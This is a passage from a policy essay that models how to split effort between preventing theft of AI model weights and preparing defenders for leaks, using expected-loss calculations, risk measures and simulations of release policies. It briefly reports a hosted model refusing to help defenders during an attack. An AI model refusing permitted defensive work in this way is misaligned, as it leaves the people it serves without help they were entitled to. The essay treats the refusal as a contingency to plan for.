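Putting all the effort into prevention does badly because the fourth unit lowers the chance of a leak only from 23% to 21%. Using that unit for preparation instead would cut the damage a leak does from 100 to 43 and the expected loss to 9.9.

At the best split, a little more money would cut the chance of a leak and the damage by the same proportion. If it didn't, moving money from one to the other would help. Setting the two proportions equal gives

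0.6e^(−x) ÷ (0.2 + 0.6e^(−x)) = 0.9e^(−y) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9e^(−y)),

which simplifies to

y − x = ln[(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Since x and y add up to 4, x is 1.45 and y is 2.55. With these numbers, the first 1.10 units of any budget go to preparation, and the rest is split equally between prevention and preparation. The best split leaves a 34% chance of a leak, although the same budget could have reduced it to 21%.

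The answer depends heavily on the two floors, 20% for the chance of a leak and 10 for the damage. The next table varies these floors and keeps everything else the same, including the 80% chance and the damage of 100 when nobody spends anything.

| Lowest possible chance | Lowest possible damage | Best spending on prevention | Best spending on preparation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1.45 | 2.55 | 5.8 |
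| 5% | 10 | 2.26 | 1.74 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 60 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 17.0 |
| 5% | 60 | 3.56 | 0.44 | 6.1 |

The floor on the chance of a leak might fall to 5% if SL5 became practical. A damage floor of 60 is closer to biology, where vaccines arrive slowly. With that floor, most of the money moves to prevention, even though prevention works no better than before. With floors of 20% and 60, no budget can bring the expected loss below 12. People who find that intolerable have to find a way to lower one of the floors, or argue, as Yudkowsky does, that nobody should build the model yet.

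The example also assumes a single kind of damage. Guarding the weights protects against every misuse of the model, but a defence prepared for a leak may work against only one. A hospital's data backups, for example, do nothing against a biological virus. If a leak brought two separate dangers, each needing its own preparation on the terms of the first example, the best spending on prevention would rise from 1.45 to about 1.64. The shift is small, but people will tend to miss it if they compare the price of a security upgrade with that of a single defence.

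### Measures other than expected loss

Measured by expected loss, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 10. Many people would give the rare disaster more weight, and how they weight it can completely change the best split of effort. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, works through two measures that banks and insurers use.

Value-at-Risk at the 95% level is the loss that a defender has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. If prevention brings the chance of a leak below 5%, this figure drops to zero, and preparation looks worthless even though a leak would do just as much damage. Chong proves that under this measure the best plan is always to spend on prevention alone, on preparation alone, or on neither.

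Tail Value-at-Risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. If a leak has a 4% chance and would do 100 units of damage, it makes up four-fifths of those outcomes, so the average is 4/5 × 100 = 80. Preparation that halves the damage also halves the average, to 40. Preparation therefore remains valuable under this measure, and the best plan can combine it with prevention.

A regulation that only requires developers to keep the five-year chance of a leak below 5% has the same defect as Value-at-Risk, because it doesn't limit the damage if a leak happens. All the developers could comply while every hospital stayed as vulnerable to a leaked model as before.

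Courbage and colleagues report a standard result that people who dislike risk more spend more on reducing the size of a possible loss (self-insurance), but not necessarily more on reducing its probability (self-protection). A more cautious defender may therefore not spend more on preventing a leak, because that money is gone whether or not the leak happens, and if prevention fails the defender faces the full damage with less money left.

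The result for self-insurance breaks down if the preparation itself might not work. A defender may pay for a measure and discover only after a leak that it was useless, so a very cautious defender could sensibly spend less on preparation. The situation with AI is similar, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Rehearsals are therefore worth paying for. A hospital that restores its records from backup once a year, for example, can find out whether the process works before an attack.

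### Whose budget it is

So far we have assumed that one person controls the whole budget. In practice, developers do most of the prevention, while software companies, hospitals and governments do most of the preparation, and each sees a different problem.

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models computer users who share one level of protection but each insure themselves, for example by keeping backups. In its "weakest-link" game, the shared protection is only as good as the least careful user's, just as a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. Extra effort on protection by anyone else is wasted, but a user's backups still help that user.

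Leak rates add up, so any developer that guards its weights better lowers the total risk. If one of four developers with a 5% yearly risk removed its own risk completely, the chance of at least one leak in five years would fall from 64% to 54%. But that developer can do nothing about the remaining 54%. A water utility can't affect the chance of a leak, so it should put all its effort into preparation. Only a government can really choose between the two, because it can pay for security research or make rules for developers, and it can also fund local defences.

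Even a government can get the balance between prevention and preparation wrong if it manages them separately, because prevention can make preparation easier. Ihori and McGuire (2008) show this in *National Adversity* with an imaginary island. Without dikes, the island floods every other year, so it has to build up its emergency food in a single dry year. Six-foot dikes cut the floods to one year in six, so the island can spread the same saving over five dry years. Fifteen-foot dikes let it spread the saving over ten.

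Officials who ignore that saving build too few dikes, and in the simplest version of the model they build none. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to focus too much on coping with disasters and too little on making them rarer, which is nearly the opposite of Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about AI policy. Unlike a flood, a leak happens only once and cannot be undone, but the central point still applies because every year without a leak is another year to build defences.

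### Who withholding really delays

Commey observes that keeping a model private delays only people who can't get an equally useful one some other way. State agencies and well-funded criminal groups have several other ways, so they don't depend on a leak. Small defenders and amateur attackers mostly lack these alternatives. Withholding a model may therefore delay a hospital's security team for longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service.

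In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 12.6 months. Defenders do so at a rate of 0.70, an average wait of about 17 months. After one year, the attackers have a 61% chance of holding an equivalent model and the defenders 50%. Publishing the weights on the first day would therefore raise the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. It would also raise the amateurs' chance from almost nothing to near certainty. Commey cautions that this does not make publication the better choice, and it is the worse choice if amateurs can do enough harm.

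Commey then scores four policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting the harm:

- keeping the model on the developer's servers, which Commey calls controlled access
- a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
- publishing the weights with safeguards at once
- publishing them at once with almost no safeguards.

The baseline also includes a one-time irreversibility cost for publishing, but none for controlled access. Other runs add one for controlled access. Controlled access was the best policy in 26% of the runs where this added cost was smallest, and in 13% of those where it was largest.

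At the baseline values, the defender-first window scores best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded weights. Over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded weights came first in 44%, the window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not odds, because Commey chose the values for illustration, and controlled access won 8% to 32% of the time depending on how widely the values varied. The direction of the effects is more useful. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when amateurs could do little harm and 38% when they could do a lot.

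### The defender-first window

A private head start protects people only if the defenders finish their work before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Call the defenders' rate of finishing m, the attackers' rate of getting a substitute s, and the length of the window w. The chance that the defenders make it is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers get their substitute. The bracket is the chance that at least one of these events happens before the window closes.

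Suppose the defenders take six months on average (m = 2), the attackers' rate is Commey's 0.95, and the window lasts half a year. Then the chance is

0.678 × (1 − e^(−1.475)) ≈ 52%.

| Change | Chance that the defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Attackers get a substitute half as fast | 57% |
| The window lasts a year | 64% |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 74% |

Slowing the attackers helps so little because the window is short. Even with no attackers, defenders who need six months on average would finish within six months only 63% of the time. If the developer never plans to publish, the window has no end, and doubling the defenders' speed or halving the attackers' speed gives the same 81% chance that the defenders finish in time.

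Guarding the weights also blocks only some of the attackers' routes. In the earlier example, the four developers together had a leak rate of about 0.205 a year. If that were part of the attackers' 0.95, perfect security at all four would raise the chance only from 52% to 54%, because attackers could still distil a model or download somebody else's. Security would matter much more if nobody else were about to publish an equally capable model.

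The real attacker rate for hacking may be higher than 0.95. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months. If attackers waited five and a half months on average, the middle of that range, s would be about 2.2 and the chance 42%. Commey warns that the gap between release dates isn't the time a given attacker needs, and nobody has measured that time or the time defenders need. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that m = 2 is generous for some defenders.

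Most of the formula's omissions make the window look better than it is. The formula assumes the defenders' fixes work. It describes one typical defender, but an attacker facing hundreds of hospitals can pick one that hasn't finished its fixes. It also ignores leaks from the chosen defenders, as Commey acknowledges.

To fill that last gap roughly, suppose that 20 defenders each hold a copy of the weights and each has a 2% yearly chance of leaking it. That adds about 0.40 to s and lowers the chance of finishing in time from 52% to 48%. With 100 such defenders, the chance falls to 37%. Giving copies to the 20 defenders is still worthwhile if it shortens the average job from six months to about five and a third months or less. Otherwise, hosted access is safer.

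Commey would tie the end of the window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 partly followed this approach. Publication waited for the developer's own safety evaluations and release preparations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. Completing those steps does not establish whether defenders had finished fixing anything.

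### Starting before the leak

Preparation has to begin before a leak, because it is slow and because a careful thief leaves nobody any signal to begin. Take a programme that needs three years, such as replacing the old control software at a country's water utilities. With four developers at a 5% yearly risk each, a government that starts today has a

0.95^12 ≈ 54%

chance of finishing before anyone steals a model. A government that waits for news of a theft has no chance of finishing first, and it is exposed for three years plus however long the theft stays secret.

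Halving each developer's yearly risk to 2.5% raises the 54% to 74%, and so does finishing the programme in 18 months. A government can therefore compare prevention and speed on price, which is easier than deciding whether denial or preparation is the right philosophy.

Prevention and preparation also have different deadlines. The developer's security has to be in place by the day the weights exist, which means before training ends. Work on defences that don't depend on any particular model can start now, but using the new model to scan software for flaws has to wait until somebody trusted has access to it. The benefits of that work still outlast the model, because a utility that learns to install fixes quickly this year will do it faster next year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same argument about dealing with the hacking threats that followed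 Claude Mythos Preview.

If the weights do become public, guarding that file is pointless from then on, and the guards should move to the next one.

Defenders should also decide in advance what to do if their hosted model refuses to help during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face. Commey suggests either a vetted model that the operator runs itself or an emergency mode that the provider unlocks for identified responders, with logs that nobody can alter without detection. If anyone can already download the model the operator runs, keeping a copy doesn't add to the risk of a leak.

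Governments could also start measuring how quickly protection reaches people. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI's help and passes them to the defenders who need them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how long repairs take. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a head start is protecting people or only giving a favoured few early access.

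### What favours denial and what favours preparation

The right split differs from one capability to another, and from one defender to another.

| Question | Denial is worth more if | Preparation is worth more if |
|---|---|---|
| When will anyone be able to download an equally capable model? | In years | In months |
| How many organisations hold such weights? | One or two, well guarded | Many, or a few careless ones |
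| What does one successful attack do? | It could kill thousands of people | The victim can recover |
| How soon can defences be ready? | In years, or nobody knows if they work | In weeks, or they already exist |
| Who is the main worry? | Amateurs with no other way to get the model | States that probably have something as good |
| Who is deciding? | The developer | A hospital or a utility |

The answers will often conflict. For hacking, they mostly favour preparing for a leak, since open-weight models follow within months and most victims recover, although fixes arrive slowly. For biology, the potential damage and the slowness of defences favour prevention, but open-weight models may be closer behind than in hacking, which would favour preparation.

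When the answers are uncertain, defenders can ask which mistakes they could reverse. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't undo its publication. Buying too many masks wastes some money, but a government that buys too few can't make the rest in a week. Both examples suggest keeping the weights private for now and starting the slow preparations at once.

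They also suggest that a developer should guard a model as strictly as its most dangerous ability requires, even if its other abilities would not justify the expense, because all of them are in the same weights file.
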